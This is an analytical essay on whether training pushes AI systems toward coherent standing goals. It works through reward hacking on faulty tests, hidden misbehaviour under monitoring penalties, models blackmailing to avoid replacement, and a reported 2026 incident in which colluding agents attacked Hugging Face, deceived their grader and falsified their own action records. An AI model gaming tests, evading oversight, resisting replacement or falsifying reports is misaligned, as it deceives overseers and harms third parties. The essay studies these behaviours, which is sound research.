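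Researchers studying the Sokoban networks had more success because they looked at the networks' internal activity during play. They could read a network's plan for moving the boxes and change its behaviour by editing that plan. A plan isn't the same as a goal, but the experiments show that researchers can decode some of what happens inside a network, despite the failure to decode raw weights.

### Before and after training

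None of these studies measures coherence in the same language model before and after training on many kinds of task, which is the comparison the argument needs. Mazeika and colleagues compared models that differed simultaneously in size, pretraining text and later training. They also trained one model further, but on preference questions, to make its choices match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. They also compared versions with and without training in reasoning, but for accuracy rather than consistency of errors.

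Mehta and colleagues came closer when they trained a model on 363 office tasks and found that it kept its steps in order better on software. That is evidence about plan coherence, which none of the measures in this table isolates:

| Measure | Sense of coherence | Trend with capability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities fitted to forced choices (Mazeika and colleagues) | Preference coherence | Rises | Models can't report a gap in their preferences, and pretraining may explain the rise |
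| Error-incoherence (Hägele and colleagues) | Consistency across attempts | Errors become more consistent on easy questions, but not on the hardest | Errors can vary through lack of skill, whatever the model's goals |
| Survey of opinions (Sohl-Dickstein) | A mixture of preference coherence and goal-directedness | People judged more intelligent entities less coherent | Only 11 people ranked the entities, and the question combined several ideas |
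| Use of ability toward a set goal (Everitt and colleagues) | Goal-directedness | Designed to separate it from ability | The goal comes from the researchers |
| Classifier of policies in small environments | Preference coherence and goal-directedness | Not tested on language models | Its ratings fell when training continued for longer |

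## Does coherence across tasks give a program a goal of its own?

Brown and Young's maze agents ranked objects consistently without having a single goal, and Mehta and colleagues' model kept its steps in better order while pursuing whatever each new task required. These results weigh against the last step of the argument, which treats a general tendency toward coherence as a form of wanting. We still need to know what goal, if any, a program has when one task ends and the next begins.

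At least three kinds of program could do well on many tasks:

- A task-follower pursues the goal that the current task sets, and drops it when the task ends.
- A grade-seeker tries to get a high reward, or whatever it takes to be a good grade, in every task.
- A program with a standing goal wants some further result, and does its tasks well because that helps to bring the result about.

All three can make excellent plans, and all three want something while they work, in Soares's behaviourist sense. The argument is alarming only if selection tends to produce a program with a standing goal, or a grade-seeker that will do a great deal to get a grade.

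### One coding task

Suppose a company asks a program to repair a function that counts the days between two dates but makes mistakes in leap years. The program can edit every file in the project, and an automatic grader will run 20 tests. Repairing the function is the easiest way to pass them, so all three programs do that and get full marks.

Suppose also that the program with a standing goal wants control of as many computers as possible. It does good work because developers keep using programs that do good work and retrain those that don't. We can now change the task in ways that separate the three:

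| Change to the task | Task-follower | Grade-seeker | Program that wants computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test wrongly treats 2028 as an ordinary year | Repairs the function and reports the faulty test | Makes the faulty test pass | Does whatever it expects will keep it in use |
| The program learns that nobody will grade the work | Repairs the function anyway | Has no reason to bother | Repairs the function if the company's trust is still useful |
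| A file contains the password to the company's servers | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone unless it would improve the grade | Uses it if nobody is likely to notice |

We still can't easily tell which kind of program we have. A task-follower told to "make all the tests pass" might take the instruction literally and edit the faulty test. A grade-seeker might not believe that nobody is grading. A patient program with a standing goal might suspect that every unguarded password is a trap and leave it alone, just as a task-follower would.

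Real cases have the same ambiguity. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues in which reasoning models that couldn't beat a chess engine sometimes edited the board instead. A task-follower that understood its task only as "win" could have done this, and so could a grade-seeker.

### What a faulty grader rewards

If the grader never makes a mistake, the three programs can earn the same score, so the reward doesn't favor any of them. But if 2% of the training tasks contain a faulty test, a program that only does honest work can earn full marks on at most 98% of tasks, while one that makes faulty tests pass can earn full marks on all of them.

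The effect on training can be larger than those two percentage points suggest. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task with a faulty test, and only one attempt cheats. The scores are a single 1 and seven 0s, with an average of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.331. Under GRPO, the method that compares each attempt with its group, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of

(1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.6

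and each honest attempt gets about −0.4. On an ordinary task where half of the attempts succeed, a success gets only +1. The rare cheat therefore gets a stronger push than honest work usually does, at least until cheating becomes common.

Developers also train for honesty and restraint, so they may penalise the cheats they catch. If an unnoticed cheat scores 1, an honest failure scores 0 and a detected cheat scores −4, and reviewers detect a fraction c of cheats, the average score from cheating is

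(1 − c) − 4c = 1 − 5c

Cheating is worthwhile unless reviewers catch at least one cheat in five. A heavier penalty lowers that threshold, but any penalty also favours cheats that are harder to notice. Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Brennan and colleagues, penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

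Even then, training may have strengthened only a habit of editing awkward tests. But Turner pointed out that training on varied tasks might favour a general interest in reward over habits like this. A general interest in doing what the user asks would help on almost as many tasks.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether training could produce that last kind of interest. On 5 September 2021, Ngo said that a mind's rough goal could just as plausibly be a concept like obedience as maximising paperclips. If developers trained an agent on a lot of data that rewarded obedience, he expected obedience to restrain it about as strongly as the survival instinct restrains people. Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo meant as strongly as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness, which hardly anyone has. He thought that optimising hard for one thing produces a concern for other things that accompanied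 it in training, as when the CoinRun agent learned to run to the wall.

Ngo answered that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them pursue it directly. His answer has become more relevant, because language models are trained on a lot of text about following instructions before reinforcement learning begins. But that training also includes a lot of text about tests and grades, so having the concept of following instructions doesn't determine which concept reinforcement learning will strengthen.

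### Planning for hypothetical worlds

Ngo asked why a planning system should have to be a consequentialist about which plans it produced. The part of the brain that recognises objects does impressive work without searching for ways to bring anything about, and he wondered whether a planner could be similar. Yudkowsky said that this was like asking for "nonwet water", because a plan is a route through time to some outcome. He argued that if a system's plans reliably lead to a particular outcome, something has selected them for that outcome, whatever the mechanism.

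Ngo then proposed a clearer case, in which a system receives a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a plan for reaching the goal. If the situation described doesn't exist, the plan might work perfectly there, but the system isn't trying to achieve anything in the world where it is running. In a summary he wrote two days later, Ngo defined a consequentialist as something that has problem-solving skills and uses them to choose actions that achieve its goals. His planner would have the skills but would not use them that way.

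In the coding example, we could ask such a planner how a program whose goal was to have many computers would behave. Its answer might well be that the program would copy the password and wait. This would show that the planner can reason about the goal without showing that the planner has it.

Yudkowsky accepted that Ngo had described a possible system, and thought it might be noticeably less dangerous. But he doubted that training would produce it. A developer could train a program entirely on hypothetical problems and get one that also cared about other things, just as selection for genetic fitness did not produce animals that care only about fitness. He also warned that a plan that would harm its readers in the imagined situation might harm its real readers too. And somebody could describe the real world to the system, which would then produce plans for the real world without any change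 in its "psychological agency".

Soares pointed out that some readers would still see a difference, because the planner only describes plans and leaves others to carry them out. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the planner was "one line of outer shell command away" from a system that acts. Developers now routinely write that line. In a coding agent, ordinary software executes the commands that a language model writes.

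Ngo also suggested that training might lead a planner to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan, especially if it could give them only a short outline. Yudkowsky replied that a program that designed tiny machines and spent 1% of its time working out how to kill its operators would be lethal. He thought the danger depended on how hard the plan was to find, not on how long it was. He said he could easily write a safe program that printed a message telling Ngo to save the world, but it wouldn't help.

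So Yudkowsky's main reply doesn't support the sixth step, because a planner can do harm with a goal a careless user typed in. His doubt about training would give the step some support, but it is a prediction about what gradient descent builds, and the exchange contains no evidence for it beyond the comparison with evolution.

Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky would raise another difficulty. Developers have to train a planner by judging its plans, and they may reward plans that look good over plans that are good. The resulting program would take its goals from the user but still choose among plans partly for their effect on the grader. A task-follower and a grade-seeker could therefore be more similar than they appear in the table.

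### Steering without seeking control

A program could have a standing goal and still not try to take over anything. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that people use "goal-directed" to mean different things, and that the kind that training or customers favour may not be the kind that leads a program to seek control.

A utility maximiser has a reason to control anything that could raise its score. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree to make red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they are rivals for it. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for something that tends to bring about an outcome in various circumstances but doesn't take every opportunity to promote it, and so need not behave this way. All real goal-directed systems are pseudo-agents to some degree,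 because exact maximisation would require too much computation.

Grace illustrates the range with a thermostat. A slightly better one might also open and close the windows. Much further along the range, a system might upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees. Near the modest end, she thinks a system made of many if-then reflexes could tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to make it tidier. Unless some of those reflexes led it to change itself, it would be under no pressure to become more coherent.

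Customers may prefer systems in the middle of this range. They want a system that can work out how to reach an objective, but if strong maximisers tend to cause damage, they have a reason not to buy one. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She also described a possible future in which customers mostly wanted systems that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture. The market has since moved toward agents that work on a task for hours, so developers want more goal-directedness than in that scenario, though not necessarily a drive for control.

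A goal's deadline matters too. Grace points out that someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game shouldn't use that time to gather resources for playing better in future. Likewise, if a grade-seeker cares only about the current episode, a server that becomes useful next year has no value to it. It might still attack the grader, because that could raise its grade within the episode.

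Nor does a program that tries to make itself more coherent necessarily succeed. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently, and corrects this by giving them the same value as pears. Its preferences have changed from

apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples

to

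apples > bananas > oranges = pears > apples

and they still go round in a circle. Grace suspects that such failures are less common than real improvements, but says she doesn't know.

*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues that earlier work had already dealt with Grace's objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk avoids them. One such version requires only a program that pursues some results forcefully, not a perfect maximiser. Grace's objection is still a good one against the step from coherence to wanting, because nobody has measured how strongly training pushes systems along her range of goal-directedness, or how far a system has to go before it becomes dangerous.

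### Scattered values and how they might merge

The same doubts apply to the idea that a single goal guides everything a program does. Shard theory, an account of learned values that Turner helped develop, holds that reinforcement produces many separate influences on decisions, called shards. Each shard becomes active in situations like those where training strengthened it. For example, a person's care for a friend becomes active when the friend is ill but hardly matters when the person is choosing a screwdriver.

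On this view, a person who values a friendship is not trying to maximise friendship. They don't search all possible lives for the one that would activate that value most strongly, and they would probably reject the strange plans such a search turned up. This fits the claim in *Contra “Strong Coherence”* that selected systems carry out computations that correlated with success in the past.

A coding program built this way might have one influence that favours passing tests, another that favours keeping the user's files intact, and a third that makes it avoid passwords. Its steps would fit together on most programming tasks because the same influences would be active in all of them. In the date example, the first two influences would conflict over the faulty test, and small changes in the situation could decide which prevailed. An observer might find a consistent ranking in the program's choices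 on familiar tasks and then see that ranking fail on an unfamiliar one.

Ngo has described how such values could become more unified, which he calls value systematization. A program comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Something similar happens in science and ethics. Newton explained falling apples and orbiting planets by the same law, and someone who dislikes cruelty, keeps promises and helps neighbours might come to decide that all of these matter because they reduce suffering.

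Merging values can change what the program does. Once our moralist values keeping promises only because it usually reduces suffering, they will break a promise when breaking it reduces suffering more. The broader value explains the old ones well enough to replace them, and the program then follows it even where the old ones would have led to a different action.

This is probably the best account of how scattered habits could become a standing goal, but it doesn't determine what that goal would be. The coding program's three habits could become special cases of doing what the user wants, or just as easily of getting good grades or remaining in use. Each of these goals is simple and covers the same training tasks, so a preference for simplicity would not by itself select a harmful one.

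Something also has to push the values to merge. People feel this pressure when they reflect on their values and when others point out inconsistencies. Training that grades each task separately creates little such pressure. Merging is more plausible in a program that reasons at length about its actions, or that has to settle conflicts between its values during a long task.

### When the training environment changes

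A standing goal would also have to survive later training. Brennan and colleagues studied how easily later training reverses what small networks have learned. Each network received two numbers, one for how much depended on completing a task and one for how much depended on following a rule, and then chose which to do. In 60 of the 144 combinations of stakes used, simulated people never rewarded breaking the rule.

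Some networks learned to predict which action would earn the reward, and others learned to repeat actions that had earned it. Some trained only on the newest example, while others also kept reviewing their whole history. After 20,000 rounds with the simulated people, all of them went through 3,000 rounds that rewarded only the task. In a separate test before those rounds, the researchers raised the task's stakes to twice the highest level in training, in situations where following the rule was always right. The table shows how often each network broke the rule:

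| What the network learned | Examples it trained on | After task-only training | At doubled stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To predict the rewarded action | Newest only | Over 97%, after 3.5 exposures to each situation | 8% |
| To predict the rewarded action | Whole history | 12%, after 21 exposures | 9% |
| To repeat rewarded actions | Newest only | 100%, after 10 exposures | 83% |
| To repeat rewarded actions | Whole history | 0% | 69% |

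The networks in the last two rows never broke the rule at the stakes used in training, but they usually broke it when the stakes doubled. A developer who tested them only at the training levels would have had poor evidence of what they would do at higher stakes. This is a simple case of the difficulty of telling a task-follower from a program that merely behaves like one.

The later training also undid good conduct within a few exposures unless the network kept training on its earlier experience. A harmful disposition could fade as easily, since when the researchers reversed the order, the prediction network that trained only on the newest example lost most of its rule-breaking within about 30 rounds. So selection at one stage does not necessarily leave a lasting goal.

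These networks had no input that identified the environment, so they could not learn to follow the rule with people and ignore it elsewhere. A language model's input often does identify the environment, so the model might learn to follow the rule only with people. Brennan and colleagues say their experiments don't establish that the same mechanisms govern language models.

In their theory, selection can favor programs that choose correctly less often. Suppose every copy of a program faces the same choice in each generation, and only copies that choose correctly reproduce. Completing the task is correct in 80% of generations, and following the rule is correct in the rest. A single copy does best by always completing the task, but a population that always does so has only about an 11% chance of surviving ten generations. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies complete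 the task and 20% follow the rule, even though copies then choose correctly only 68% of the time on average.

Selection of this kind favours copies that behave differently from one another, for the same reason that the bettors in Blume and Easley's market split their money between heads and tails. The result depends on all copies facing the same conditions and on losers leaving no copies. By contrast, the networks that reward training taught to repeat rewarded actions moved toward always choosing the action with the better odds.

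### Cheating that spreads

If a program learns to cheat on one kind of task, its behavior on other tasks can help us work out why. A program with a narrow habit should cheat only on that kind of task. One that seeks high grades should cheat wherever it expects to be graded, and one with a standing goal should misbehave where that serves the goal.

Brennan and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained to exploit coding tests later behaved badly in unrelated safety tasks. This suggests that the models learned more than a narrow habit. However, the unrelated tasks were also tests, and a model that has learned to look for what a tester wants may approach them the same way.

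*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a weaker effect. The researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated) and compared it with a version trained without the hacks. Both versions scored 0% for misaligned answers on the main test. The researchers suspected there might be subtler effects, so they also tested for deception on three datasets, and concluded that reward hacking causes some misaligned behaviour.

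They also looked inside the network and found that one pattern of activity, which they call a "toxic persona", was noticeably stronger in the version trained on hacks, even on the questions where all its answers were acceptable. This suggests that the model had learned something about what kind of character to be.

Such an effect makes sense for a network first trained to predict what people write. In stories and news reports, someone who cheats at work is more likely than average to lie about other things. Training a model to cheat may therefore make it act more like that kind of person in general, including in ways that no grader rewarded.

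If character explains why misbehaviour spreads from one setting to others, it should spread less when the instructions permit the original cheating, because a person who uses an exploit with permission is not being dishonest. A program that seeks grades should still look for flaws in the next grader, because permission would not reduce its interest in grades. If the program has a stable goal, its misbehaviour in different settings should serve a common outcome, and it should sometimes give up a good grade to reach that outcome. Neither study identifies such an outcome.

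One experiment that Brennan and colleagues mention comes closer to showing that a model has a goal of its own. Anthropic (2025) put models in simulated jobs, where the models resorted to blackmail when something threatened their assigned goals or their continued operation. A model that resists replacement may have a standing goal of survival, or it may be protecting the job it was given or acting out a familiar story about a machine facing shutdown.

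### Agents that studied their grader

The largest body of evidence comes from an incident rather than an experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

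Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. They soon found a way to produce the answers without doing the work. That would have been enough if they had cared only about submitting the right answer, but they expected a grader to read the record of their work and disqualify them for getting the answer improperly. According to METR, OpenAI had probably not included any such check.

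The agents therefore worked together extensively to understand and deceive the grading system. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the grader worked, rather than to steal answers. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small.

The agents behaved much more like the grade-seeker in the date example than the task-follower, which would have reported that the task was impossible. They treated the grader as an obstacle and spent days trying to get round it. But they also understood passing the grader to be part of the job, so an extreme and literal form of task-following could produce much of the same behaviour. OpenAI ran several models in the test and described one as highly persistent, so some of the effort may reflect persistence that developers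 had trained for.

Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit a program that cares only about its own grade. METR found that some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. Several of them believed the grader would disqualify them anyway, which made the sacrifice smaller. Agents also warned newcomers not to look at the improperly obtained answers, so that they wouldn't be disqualified too. Brennan and colleagues, summarising the investigation, mention cooperation that didn't benefit the helpers.

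Not every agent joined in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, describes one that decided not to take any part. According to a paraphrase of its reasoning, it judged that another agent was probably running harmful code through a Hugging Face account, and called this malicious. A grade-seeker might have refused for fear of getting caught, but the paraphrase has this agent objecting to the harm.

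People help strangers and refuse to join crimes in the text that models learn from, so the character explanation fits these cases better than reward-seeking does. Reward-seeking better explains why so much of the effort went toward the grader. Both could easily operate together. Training for results would make the agents persistent, and the text would give them ideas about how colleagues behave. If so, the same model could produce one agent that attacks and another that refuses, depending on what each had read and been asked to do.

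A stable goal explains less of the agents' behavior. Their projects concerned this test and its grader, and METR's main findings describe no further aim connecting them. The activity declined when many of the runs ended, but this isn't evidence against a stable goal, because an agent can't pursue any goal once it stops running. A program willing to wait to pursue a lasting goal might also have avoided such a conspicuous attack, so the incident is weak evidence about programs that would hide their goals.

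METR analysed only the agents that took part in the shared messages, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, so the findings don't describe how a typical agent behaved. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise.

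The records of a single week also don't show where the behaviour came from. METR has since called for independent investigations into whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened such misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If they did, the incident would be evidence that selection for success produced the agents' interest in the grader. But the behaviour could also have come from the instructions, the impossible tasks and what the agents told one another.
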